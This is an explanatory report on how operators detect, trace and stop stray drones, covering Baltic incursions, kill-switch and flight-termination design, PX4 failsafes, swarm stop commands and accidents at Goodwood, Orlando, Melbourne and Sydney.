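Attack drones have no reason to broadcast their identity, so the countries they stray into have to rely on physical detection, such as radar. Even when those countries detect a drone, they may not respond. On 10 March 2022 a Tu-141, a Soviet-designed jet drone about 14 metres long, came from the direction of Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia. It damaged parked cars but hurt nobody. NATO said afterwards that its air defences had tracked the flight. The drone was over Romania for only about three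 minutes, which left little time to respond, but it then spent about 40 minutes over Hungary and several more over Croatia. Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said NATO and the EU should have reacted.

### The Baltic and Finnish incidents of 2026

Ukraine attacked Russian ports near Estonia and Finland with thousands of drones in 2026, and some strayed into neighbouring countries. By late November, 39 had entered Estonia on 12 days, and six had come down there, including one that a Romanian pilot shot down in May. These figures cover only known drones. On 24 August somebody found wreckage near Aakre, but the air force did not know when that drone had arrived, so it had issued no alert.

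Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that Estonian surveillance systems detected unusually heavy activity near the border at about 9.30 p.m. on 30 March. The military sent out its first warning before any drone crossed. Fewer than ten drones then entered Estonia, and allied fighter jets tracked them. The pilots sometimes had a chance to fire but did not. Colonel Uku Arold, a military spokesman, said such decisions depend partly on whether a missile or debris could hit people or land in another country. By morning the authorities had 49 reports from the public and three possible crash sites to check. Although radar and jets had followed the drones, people still had to search for the wreckage on the ground.

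Estonia had a similar amount of warning on 1 September. At about 2 a.m. the air force could see roughly a dozen drones near the border, its commander, Riivo Valge, says in ERR News' *Drone crossed Estonia's border in southeast, says air force commander*. An hour later one turned towards the city of Narva, so the military alerted residents, activated ground defences and sent up Turkish jets, but the drone veered back into Russia. About half an hour later another crossed in the south-east, far from Narva, and flew unpredictably near the border. The jets did not fire, and no drone came down in Estonia. A commander who can locate a dozen drones near a border still cannot tell which one will cross next.

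In other cases the sensors failed. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *أوروبا تواجه مشكلة المسيّرات الأوكرانية مع استهداف كييف للأراضي الروسية* that a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives had crashed in the country undetected in May. Days later, NATO jets accompanied an unidentified drone over Lithuania, but the military lost contact with it and had to search for it. In Latvia, two drones flew in from Russia on 7 May and crashed. One exploded at an oil depot and damaged four empty tanks. The prime minister said Latvia had not deployed anti-drone systems quickly enough. Comănescu (2026) recounts in *Războiul din Ucraina se extinde la granițele nordice ale NATO* that her defence minister resigned and her coalition collapsed within a week.

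Pilots who do fire can miss. Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during another wave of strikes on Russia, on the night before 11 November. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot one down over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). They have succeeded on other occasions, including in June, when French jets shot down a drone over Latvia, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days*.

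Herem gives several reasons why Estonia cannot easily shoot down more drones. Most stay for only a few minutes, fly low and keep close to Russia. Gunners cannot fire towards the border or in directions where falling ammunition might hit people. Keeping ground defences ready around the clock all year would take more than 1,000 people. Better sensors would give more warning but would not remove any of these limits.

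### Tracing a drone after it comes down

A wreck can reveal an owner even if the drone never broadcast anything. In the United States, the registration number should be on a label, and the maker usually marks the serial number on the airframe. Police can search for either number in DiSCVR to find the registered owner. If the drone is unregistered, they can ask the maker which dealer received it, then ask that dealer who bought it. This fails if the owner removed the numbers, built the drone from parts or paid in cash.

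The flight log is more useful for learning what went wrong. Many consumer drones record their position, battery level, motor commands and the pilot's inputs many times a second. The first recorded position normally shows where the flight began. Later entries may show whether the pilot's signal disappeared, a motor stopped responding or the satellite position suddenly jumped. A spoofed drone logs false positions, but investigators can compare these with its compass and motion sensor readings. If the logged positions show a sharp turn that the motion sensors did not register, the satellite data are suspect. Fire, water or encryption can make the log unreadable. When every drone in a fleet runs the same software, a readable log from one may explain why the others strayed.

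Without a log, investigators can only narrow down the launch point. Last known direction and maximum flying time help, but not much for a long-range machine. A drone that can fly for eight hours at 70 miles an hour could have started anywhere within 560 miles.

A drone's parts can identify the model and sometimes its maker. After drones entered Finland in late March 2026, the authorities identified one as a Ukrainian AN-196, Comănescu reports. Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) reports that police said a Ukrainian drone that crashed in Finland that weekend still had an unexploded warhead. Searchers may therefore have to make a wreck safe before examining it. Identifying the model may not show who launched the drone. Investigators knew that the drone in Zagreb was a Tu-141, but both Ukraine and Russia denied launching it.

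Recovered parts also may not show why a drone went astray. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately sent drones through Estonian airspace, and the surviving pieces could not prove otherwise. Herem said possible causes included mistakes in the drones' settings, Russian jamming and Russian gunfire. He said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for the drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November.

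## Remote kill switches, from one machine to a fleet

An operator who has found a stray machine will usually try its normal controls first, for example by ordering a drone to land. If that fails, the operator may be able to use a kill switch, a remote cut-off separate from the machine's normal control system. This separation lets it stop a drone whose flight computer has frozen or whose ordinary radio no longer works.

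### How a kill switch works

A complete kill switch adds four parts to a drone:

- a second radio receiver, preferably on a different frequency from the pilot's, so that interference on one frequency does not block both
- a second battery, so that the switch still works if the drone's own power supply fails
- a relay, which is a switch that an electrical signal opens and closes, on the wire that powers the flight computer or the motors
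- a transmitter that confirms to the operator that the relay has opened

When the operator sends the stop command, the receiver opens the relay and cuts power to the flight computer. The motors stop because they no longer receive commands. This is a hard stop, so a drone in the air falls. The switch cannot land the drone, because landing requires the flight computer. The receiver must also be able to recognise genuine commands, or anyone with a suitable transmitter could bring the drone down.

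### If the switch itself fails

The type of relay in a kill switch determines what happens to the drone when the switch's battery dies. A normally closed relay lets current through when the relay itself has no power, while a normally open one does so only when it has power.

With a normally closed relay, the drone keeps flying. This avoids needless crashes, but the operator can no longer stop the drone and may not know it. With a normally open relay, the drone falls at once. Some healthy drones will crash for no good reason, but none will stay in the air with an unpowered switch. (A relay whose contacts have stuck together defeats both designs.)

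Neither kind of relay responds by itself to a lost radio signal. If interference blocks the stop command but the receiver still has power, a normally open relay stays closed and the drone flies on. Stopping it requires a watchdog that opens the relay when the operator's heartbeat signal no longer arrives.

Suppose that on each outing of a fleet of 1,000 drones, each kill switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power and each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of straying. With normally open relays, an average of one healthy drone falls per outing. With normally closed relays, an average of one drone per outing flies with a dead switch, which matters only if that drone also strays. If the two faults are unrelated, both hit the same drone about once in 10,000 outings.

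Given these invented figures, most operators would choose normally closed relays. They would have less reason to if one event could cause both faults, or if a runaway would do much more harm than a crash. Both concerns arose at Goodwood in southern England in July 2019.

### The Alauda accident

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda flew a 95-kilogram electric quadcopter in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome. The Airspeeder Mk II was a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a pilot. It had no satellite navigation, so it could not return home or stay inside a geofence. Its only backup was a kill switch, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

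The switch had its own battery and used 433 MHz, while the pilot's controls used 915 MHz. To activate it, a crew member had to type a command on a laptop, which sent the command through a bare circuit board hanging from its USB cable. The link was one-way, so if it broke, the crew would not find out until they needed it. Alauda used a normally closed relay so that the pilot could still fly the drone if the kill switch failed.

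The crew tested the kill switch before take-off and it worked. About 65 seconds into the flight, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot realised he had lost control and told the crew member beside him, who tried the switch, but it had no effect.

Alauda had programmed the drone to hold its last throttle setting and level itself if it lost the pilot's signal. The drone had been climbing, so it kept climbing, initially at about 2,000 feet a minute. The pilot told the guests to take cover, and the aerodrome warned air traffic control. After more than four minutes, the drone reached roughly 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick.

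The battery then ran down and the drone fell. It hit a wheat field at about 80 kilometres an hour, 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. The crash injured nobody. The AAIB calculated that the drone struck with 24,800 joules, and noted that a blunt five-kilogram object can kill with about 140 joules. A stronger wind could have carried the drone over Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people.

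### What the investigators could and could not establish

The AAIB could not determine exactly why the pilot lost control, because the drone carried no flight recorder and the crash damaged its electronics. It is also unclear why the kill switch failed. Its relay and one battery lead had come off the circuit board. Losing either part would have disabled the switch, but the impact could have detached both. When the investigators reattached the parts, the switch worked every time.

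Investigators found that Alauda had built the electronics badly. The kill switch ran on a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, and the failure of any one wire would have disabled it. It shared a box with the flight controller, and the boards inside were held in place with Velcro and had never been tested for vibration. The crew had taken the box from a second Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before, and nobody had inspected the boards since. A single knock or the vibration of the motors could therefore have damaged both the normal controls and the backup (a common-cause failure), though nobody can prove that this happened.

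The successful test before take-off showed little about how the kill switch would work in flight. The day before, Alauda had carried the control box to the edges of the flying area to check the pilot's signal, but it did not check the kill switch's signal there. The box was outside the drone during this check, so Alauda could not tell whether the aluminium frame weakened the signal.

Alauda gave conflicting accounts. In its accident report, it told the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed to the AAIB that events had happened differently. In an internal investigation sent to the AAIB in 2020, Alauda attributed the lost signal to a radio frequency conflict and acknowledged that the kill switch had not activated.

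The CAA had approved the flights the day before the accident without meeting the company or inspecting the drone. Its staff knew that the design had many weak points, so they relied on the kill switch to bring the drone down before it reached the guests. At the permitted limits of 11 metres a second and 20 metres above the ground, the drone would travel 22 metres as it fell. Even with a working switch, the crew would have had only 2.1 seconds to react to keep it inside the 45-metre safety buffer. The drone actually reached 25 metres a second, fast enough to cross the whole buffer even if the crew had cut the power instantly.

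The AAIB argues that a normally open relay would have been safer, because the drone was supposed to fly over an area clear of people. It also recommends that this kind of drone have a kill switch that activates automatically when the pilot's signal disappears. The relay would have helped if the kill switch had lost power, and the automatic cut-off would have helped if interference had blocked both radios. Over a crowd, however, either change could turn a minor electrical fault into a fatal accident.

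### The Army's switch for eight drones

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a switch that the US Army Research Laboratory built for tests with several drones at once. The laboratory's rules called for a safety observer for each drone, which becomes impractical as the number of drones grows. An operator may also see that one drone is misbehaving without knowing which one. The ground station therefore has a numbered switch for each of eight drones and another that stops them all.

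It works as follows:

1. The ground station broadcasts a request for a heartbeat about seven times a second.
2. The kill switch on each drone answers with its own number, which keeps a light on at the ground station. If a unit fails to answer 15 requests in a row, its light goes out after just over two seconds.
3. When the operator flips a switch, the ground station sends the stop command and repeats it in every cycle.
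4. The kill switch on the drone opens its relay, which cuts the flight computer's power, and sends back a confirmation that turns on a second light.

Like Alauda, the laboratory used a relay that stays closed without power, so that a dead battery or lost link would not crash a healthy drone. The heartbeat makes this choice much easier to defend because it gives the operator a warning that Alauda's crew did not have. When a light goes out, the operator knows that the kill switch may not work and can land the drone while its normal controls still work.

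The laboratory tested all eight units on a bench, with lights in place of the relays. The stop commands worked within a fraction of a second, even when the operator stopped every unit at once. The confirmations were less reliable, because when all eight units replied together, the ground station might pick up only four of them, apparently at random. Repetition solved most of this problem. If each reply has an even chance of getting through, the chance of missing the same unit 15 times in a row is about 1 in 33,000.

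One of the three units in the field tests controlled a real drone, which stayed on the ground with its rotors spinning. Its flight computer lost power almost immediately, but the rotors kept turning for about another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate power supply. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 37 metres in that time.

In another test, the team drove a unit by truck to the far end of the field, 664 metres away. The stop command still worked, but the heartbeat disappeared several times, for up to a few seconds, until the team adjusted the antenna. A switch that cut the power at the first missed heartbeat could have brought down a healthy drone. The manufacturer rates the radios for 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight, more than 40 times the distance tested.

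Marshall and Everson did not test the system in flight, and they advise users to check its range in the air before relying on it. The ground station also has a "revive" command that restores power, but it can't rescue a falling drone because the flight computer restarts with the motors disarmed.

| | Alauda | Army laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per ground station | 1 | 8 |
| Relay when the switch has no power | Closed, so the drone flies on | Closed, so the drone flies on |
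| Can the operator see whether the switch still works? | No | Yes, from the heartbeat |
| Confirmation of a stop | None | Yes, sometimes delayed |
| Use in flight | Failed in the accident | Not tested |

### What missile and rocket ranges require

Missile and rocket ranges hold remote cut-offs, which they call flight termination systems, to a much stricter standard. Some of these systems destroy the vehicle with an explosive charge. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common requirements for US test ranges. The requirements apply whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies an earlier edition, with minor changes, at the Esrange space centre in Sweden.

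Under the US standard, the range assigns the radio frequency, and its own safety staff normally operate the controls. At Goodwood, Alauda's crew had to give the show and decide when to crash their aircraft. Alauda's boards never underwent the vibration, shock and temperature tests that the standard includes for components. An FAA document in the Federal Register (2025) treats termination and tracking as two parts of one safety system, since range staff need to know where a vehicle is before deciding to destroy it.

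The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required US launch operators to show that a rocket's flight termination system had a predicted reliability of 99.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take almost 3,000 trials without a failure, so operators calculated the reliability from the known reliabilities of the components. The rules also required duplicate components and prohibited any single fault that could disable the system or trigger it dangerously by accident. The FAA has since moved to newer rules, known as Part 450.

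A single fault can leave a lone relay stuck closed or open it by mistake, but several relays together can guard against both errors. The table assumes that each relay has a 1 per cent chance of failing to cut the power when it should and a 1 per cent chance of cutting it by accident, and that the relays' faults are independent.

| Arrangement | Fails to stop the drone | Stops it by accident |
|---|---|---|
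| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and either can cut the power | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two, and both must open | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three, and any two must open | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The three-relay arrangement cuts both risks more than 30-fold. That benefit shrinks if all three relays share a battery, or a box like the one on the Airspeeder. A rocket can also carry the extra weight more easily than a 290-gram Perdix drone can.

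### Landing first, cutting power second

Marshall and Everson call for a "soft kill" in future versions, because cutting the flight computer's power almost guarantees damage to the drone. A sensible sequence would be to send the normal landing command first and cut the power only if the drone does not start to descend. But a drone travelling at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres during a ten-second wait, which may take it over a road or a crowd. Near a road or crowd, the operator may have to cut the power immediately, even though a falling drone is most dangerous there.

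A parachute can make a hard stop less dangerous. The AAIB describes systems that shut off a drone's power and open a parachute when they detect a problem. If a parachute had slowed the Airspeeder to five metres a second, the aircraft would have landed with about a twentieth of the energy. But it would also have drifted further in the wind, and a parachute needs enough height to open.

### Broadcasting a stop command to a large fleet

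*Wireless event-based kill-switch for safe and autonomous UAS operation* (Uddin, Ahad and Kafi, 2023) proposes a switch that can stop 16 flying drones at a time. Individual switches are less useful with hundreds of drones, because an operator has no time to find the right one for each. The operator needs one command that reaches the whole fleet.

The simplest way to send a shutdown command is to broadcast it from one transmitter. Every drone in range receives it at almost the same moment, so stopping 1,000 drones takes no longer than stopping one. Doubling the range takes four times the power, and hills and buildings can block the signal however strong it is.

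Repeating the broadcast helps if the misses are random. If each transmission has a 5 per cent chance of missing any one drone, the first leaves about 50 of 1,000 drones flying and the second leaves two or three. After the fourth, the chance that any are still flying is below 1 per cent. At the Army system's rate, four transmissions take about half a second. But a drone behind a hill will probably miss all of them.

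### Passing the command from drone to drone

Drones can also relay the command to one another, which can carry it around a hill or beyond the range of the operator's transmitter. The Army system's radios can relay messages, but its designers left that feature for future work.

The time needed to relay a command through a fleet depends on which drones can reach each other. Suppose any drone can contact any other, and in each round every drone that has the command sends it to one other drone at random. At first, almost every message reaches a drone without the command, so the number of drones that have it roughly doubles each round. Reaching most of a fleet of N drones takes about log₂ N rounds, or about ten for 1,000 drones.

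After that, most messages go to drones that already have the command. When nearly all N drones are sending, the chance that a particular drone receives nothing in a round is about (1 − 1/N)^N, or roughly 37 per cent. The number still waiting therefore falls to 37 per cent of its previous value in each round, and reaching the last one takes about ln N further rounds, or seven for 1,000 drones. The total is about

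log₂ N + ln N

which gives 17 rounds for 1,000 drones and 34 for a million. With one round every 0.15 seconds, the interval between the Army system's broadcasts, 1,000 drones would all have the command in about two and a half seconds.

Small drones often have short-range radios, which makes relaying slower. If 1,024 drones fly in a square, in 32 rows of 32, and each can reach only the drones directly beside, ahead of and behind it, a command needs 62 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner. That takes about nine seconds at the same rate. In a square of a million drones, it needs 1,998 steps and about five minutes. The time depends on how many radio ranges wide the swarm is. Packing more drones into the same area adds no steps, but makes them more likely to transmit over one another.

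If a swarm splits into two groups that are out of radio range of each other, a command that starts in one group won't reach the other, however often it is repeated, until the groups meet again or the operator gets a transmitter within range of the second group. Bad terrain and jamming can split a swarm this way, and they also make a drone more likely to go astray.

A relayed hard stop can also fail because a drone that cuts its power immediately may crash before it passes the command on. Designers could make each drone forward the command several times before obeying it, or have the command set a stopping time for the whole swarm, say 15 seconds ahead. A shared stopping time would give the message time to spread, but each drone would fly on for up to 15 seconds and all of them would need accurate clocks.

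In a self-healing swarm, like the one Perdix was meant to be, the remaining drones may take over the work of any that stop. The operator must therefore cancel the task for the whole swarm as well as stop individual drones.

### Confirming that every drone has stopped

Confirmations are harder to scale than stop commands, because all the drones in a fleet can receive one broadcast at once but cannot all reply at once on one channel. If the Army's ground station could still pick up four random replies per cycle from a fleet of 1,000, it would take nearly five minutes on average to hear from every drone, because most later replies would come from drones it had already heard.

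Too many replies at once could disable the ground station radio that sends the stop command. Marshall and Everson found that their radios could hold only 20 messages of the standard 19-byte size. If 21 arrived at once, the radio crashed and someone had to restart it. The team cut each message to one byte and recommended different radios for fleets of more than eight drones.

One remedy is to give each drone its own time to reply. At five milliseconds each, 1,000 replies take five seconds. Drones that relay messages can also combine their reports. A list with one yes-or-no entry for each of 1,000 drones takes 125 bytes, so every drone could merge the lists it receives and pass on the result. The operator would then see which drones had not reported, as long as each drone's kill-switch radio kept working after the stop.

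Even a complete list does not prove that every drone has stopped, because the Army unit sends its confirmation after opening the relay, when the rotors may still be turning, and does not measure whether they stop. If no reply arrives, the drone may still be flying, it may have stopped without its reply getting through, or a crash may have destroyed its radio. The operator then needs radar, cameras or people on the ground to find out which.

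### Claims about whole-swarm deactivation

A few makers of military swarms now advertise a way to deactivate the whole group. One is Auterion, whose Nemyx software runs on each drone and lets one person direct several. In a Florida test on 13 January 2026, one operator used it to send three armed drones against three targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Auterion says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation and the final approach.

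The Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing Forbes and Auterion, reports that Nemyx can deactivate an entire swarm instantly in an emergency. The trade publication iHLS describes a certified safety layer that lets commanders arm or disarm the whole swarm instantly. These may be different functions, because disarming a drone makes its warhead safe but doesn't necessarily stop it flying. A disarmed drone could still injure someone when it comes down. Neither account gives test results, such as how many drones the feature stopped or how long that took.

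The maker's other claims suggest that the feature depends on working radios. In an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that even without any communication, each drone "will use its best efforts to hit its target". A drone that was cut off in this way could not receive an order to disarm. Meier also says the swarm's network is hard to jam because the drones are much closer to one another than to the jammer. If so, a disarm order could spread despite jamming once it reached one drone, but the operator would still have to reach that first drone.

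Auterion has shown Nemyx with at least 20 drones, and Meier told Janes in January 2026 that the design could support hundreds. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious about the field as a whole. It describes current swarms as one operator controlling several machines, and notes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. A disarm command that works on 20 drones in an exercise has not yet been tested against wartime jamming, split groups and damaged radios.

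## Fallbacks that act without a command

A stop command works only if it reaches the machine, whereas a fallback starts by itself when something fails, so it can still work without a radio link. The simplest fallback needs only an onboard watchdog that monitors the heartbeat, a regular signal from the pilot or ground station. If the heartbeat stops for too long, the drone does whatever its operator chose before take-off.

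Most operators choose one of four behaviours:

| Behaviour | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors and position sensing | The drone stays up until its battery runs low |
| Return | The same, with enough charge and a clear path home | It hits a building or another drone on the way |
| Land on the spot | Motors and some sense of height | It comes down on whatever is below, such as water or a road |
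| Cut the motors | Only the cut-off itself | It falls |

The behaviours that need the least equipment tend to be the most dangerous for people below. Alauda chose none of the four behaviours for the Airspeeder, so it kept climbing.

### How the PX4 autopilot responds to a lost link

PX4 is open-source flight software for drones. Its manual, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, describes what happens when the pilot's radio link disappears:

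1. PX4 waits for a set time in case the signal comes back. The drone keeps following the last stick position it received, so the manual advises keeping this wait short.
2. The drone hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings, for a second set period. The link may return during this time, or the pilot may override the fallback by switching to another flight mode. Moving the sticks is not enough.
3. If neither happens, PX4 carries out the chosen action. It can keep hovering, return, land, stop the motors or "terminate" the flight, which moves every control to a preset position and can open a parachute.

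If an operator sets the first wait to one second and the second to five, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers another 15 metres on its old instructions, hovers for five seconds, and then heads home. On a long-range flight, the operator might choose a longer hover so that a brief gap in the signal, like those in the Army laboratory's field test, does not end the mission.

PX4 has similar fallbacks for other problems, and most of them also begin with the hover by default.

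| Trigger | Actions the operator can choose | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's radio link lost | Hover, return, land, stop motors, terminate | Yes, entirely or only in certain automatic modes |
| Ground station link lost | Hover, return, land, stop motors, terminate | Yes, entirely or only in certain modes |
| Geofence crossed | Warn, hover, return, land, terminate | Yes |
| Battery only just sufficient to get home | Warn, return (the default) | Yes |
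| Maximum flight time reached | Return | Off unless the operator sets a limit |
| Wind above a set speed | Warn, hover, return, land, terminate | Off unless the operator chooses an action |

If two fallbacks start at once, PX4 takes the more severe action. A drone set to return when it loses contact with its pilot and to land when it loses contact with its ground station will land if it loses both, even over a lake.

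Operators have good reasons to turn off some of these fallbacks. A survey drone on a preset route does not need a pilot's signal and may fly out of radio range on purpose. But if the operator has set PX4 to ignore the loss of both links, the drone will finish its route even if someone wants to call it back.

PX4 also leaves its most drastic responses off by default. If the drone flips over in mid-air, PX4 terminates the flight only if the operator has enabled that function. During take-off, however, a flip always stops the motors.

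A fallback can also fail when the equipment it depends on stops working. Hovering over one spot and returning home both require a position fix. When a multicopter running PX4 loses its position, it switches to a mode that holds its height but leaves the steering to the pilot. If jamming has blocked both the satellite signals and the pilot's radio, nobody can steer the drone, and a wind of eight metres a second would carry it almost 500 metres in a minute.

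### Geofences

The simplest PX4 geofence is a cylinder around the drone's home position. The drone compares its own position with the boundary, so the fence works without a radio link. Spoofing defeats the fence if the false position is inside it.

The fence normally acts only after the drone has crossed it. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and brakes at five metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. Operators therefore have to leave a gap between the fence and the nearest people. PX4 has an experimental setting that acts when the drone's current motion is about to take it across the fence.

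An operator can also put the fence in the wrong place. On 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and fell during a light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a child in the face and chest, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child, who was seven, needed open-heart surgery.

The agency found in its final report that the show's flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of line, which brought the drones closer to spectators, and that the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash that seriously injured* reports that the drone reached up to 66 miles an hour before crossing the fence and was still travelling at about 45 when it hit the boy. At 66 miles an hour, a drone covers 18 metres in 0.6 seconds. A correctly placed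 fence would have left more room, but no fence can stop a drone in that time if its motors or controls have failed.

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission lets the operator stop a drone whether or not the link works, whereas a lost-link fallback acts only when the link fails. The ground station keeps sending new permissions, and the drone may fly only while it holds a valid one. To stop the drone, the operator stops renewing its permission. No message has to get through, so a hill or a jammer cannot block the stop.

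If a machine's permission to operate expires after ten minutes, a runaway can continue for at most ten minutes after its last renewal. But a ten-minute network failure also stops every healthy unit in the fleet. A longer permission makes these stoppages rarer but lets a runaway travel further.

| Length of permission | Distance a runaway can cover at 15 metres a second | Network failure that stops the whole fleet |
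|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 54 km | 1 hour |

Frequent renewals keep more drones flying through a short network failure, but they also delay a deliberate stop. Suppose each drone gets a new ten-minute permission only when the old one runs out, and the drones renew at staggered times. When the network fails, some have nearly ten minutes left and others only seconds, so a one-minute failure stops about a tenth of the fleet. If every drone renews once a minute instead, each has at least nine minutes left and a one-minute failure stops none of them. But after the operator refuses to renew, each drone flies on for nine to ten minutes, compared with an average of five under the first scheme.

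A soft stop is the safer choice when a permission runs out, because cutting the motors would let a network failure bring down a thousand healthy drones. The timer should also be separate from the flight computer, for the same reason a kill switch has its own receiver. Otherwise, the fault that makes a drone run away may also stop it from checking its permission.

Two settings in PX4's manual come closest to a permission that the operator keeps renewing. One requires authorisation from an outside system before the motors start, and the other sets a maximum flight time. Both are off by default. The first applies only before take-off, and the second is fixed in advance.

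### Battery life as the last limit

If every other safeguard fails, the battery still runs down. That is what finally ended the Airspeeder's climb. Battery life needs no software to enforce it, but it gives nobody any control over where the machine comes down. A drone that flies for 20 minutes at 15 metres a second can end up 18 kilometres away. The Shadow reached Colorado. A robot that recharges itself from sunlight or at a docking station may have no such limit at all. (Some munitions carry self-destruct devices so that they do not stay dangerous indefinitely.)

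A low battery can also stop the other fallbacks from working, because flying home takes energy. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second through the air, with a wind of eight metres a second behind it, moves away at 23 metres a second over the ground but can return at only seven. After a ten-minute flight out, the return takes about 33 minutes, so a fixed rule such as "turn back at half charge" would leave the drone well short of home. PX4 therefore estimates the remaining flying time and by default sends the drone home when it has only just enough to get there. Operators can also set three battery levels, commonly one for a warning, a lower one for a return and the lowest for an immediate landing.

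### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

Drone shows provide some of the best evidence of how fallbacks behave in large groups. On 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 Damoda Newton drones for a display over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. Each was a 725-gram quadcopter that followed a preset path. The drones could pass within about 1.5 metres of one another and had no collision-avoidance sensors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the flight from a recording of the ground station's screen (*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, 2025).

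The manufacturer's wind limit was eight metres a second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured seven on the ground, and the pilot pointed out that they had not checked the wind at the altitude of the show. The crew took no more readings. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the company's new managers were waiting to see the display. The pilot answered "terrified" when the copilot reached the checklist item on the pilot's confidence.

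| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch, which begins after a ten-second countdown |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones show errors because they are out of position |
| Over the next 30 seconds | Another 78 are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving to the show area, as programmed |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hold but has not selected any drones to receive it |
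| 18:31:48 | A second hold order reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to cut the motors of a fly-away |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone gets back |

In total, 427 drones ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236 of them. The wind had reached 18.5 metres a second as the swarm moved out. The ground station showed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout, but neither pilot knew about the display, which had no alarm. An automatic wind limit like PX4's, if turned on, might have acted sooner.

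### What the Melbourne fallbacks did

The Newton's software was designed to handle some errors automatically and leave others to the pilot. A drone with a low battery was supposed to return by itself. One that crossed the geofence was supposed to turn back, and its motors would shut down if it stayed outside. For an autopilot failure, the pilot had to order the return. A drone that was merely out of position got no automatic response, and the pilot was to step in only if it kept moving further away.

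At least 11 drones crossed the geofence. When the ground station lost contact, some drones were trying to return, and most of those with critical errors were landing where they were. Seven were still trying to perform the show.

The recorded data in the ATSB's report show most of the drones still in the hold mode that the pilot had ordered, with no sign that they had switched out of it. These data seem to contradict the report's summary, where the ATSB says that fallback modes led most of the drones to descend into the water. The manufacturer examined the logs from drones that had stayed dry and found motors at full throttle and drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees. It concluded that the drones descended because their motors could no longer provide enough lift.

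A quadcopter resists wind by leaning into it, which points part of its thrust sideways. The share of thrust that still holds the drone up is the cosine of the tilt angle. At 53 degrees that is 60 per cent, so the rotors must produce about 1.7 times the drone's weight to maintain height. If the drones had drifted instead of holding position, they could have stayed closer to level and perhaps kept flying, but the wind would have carried them out of the show area.

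After the drones went offline, the copilot asked whether they could land them, and the pilot replied that drones without a connection could not be selected. Some may have lost contact because they were already underwater. Five minutes later, the crew turned the network's antennas towards the harbour to try to reconnect with any that were left.

The ATSB notes that an earlier command for the whole swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions, although the operator's emergency procedures listed this as an option.

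The pilot had also left too small a gap for the conditions, an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty. The operator's own rules required 70 metres for a show of about that height, and the ATSB calculated that the show would have needed more than 100 metres in wind at twice the permitted speed. The investigators could not establish whether any drone went beyond the exclusion zone, the area closed to the public.

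### Sydney, 25 May 2026

Almost three years later, the British company Skymagic lost 89 of about 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay during the Vivid Sydney festival. Skymagic blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the company said that some drones could no longer determine their positions accurately enough and started emergency landings. The pilots then ordered the fleet to stop in mid-air, checked that it was stable and sent the unaffected drones home.

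*Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) quotes a similar account from a witness who commented online that the drones flashed coloured lights, froze for about five minutes and then flew back. Tomlin also mentions reports that about 100 of the drones carried pyrotechnics.

Radio interference can plausibly cause position errors. In Melbourne, satellite positions alone could be wrong by several metres, so a receiver on the ground supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres. If Skymagic's drones received similar corrections by radio, one burst of interference could have both weakened their link to the pilots and made their position estimates less accurate.

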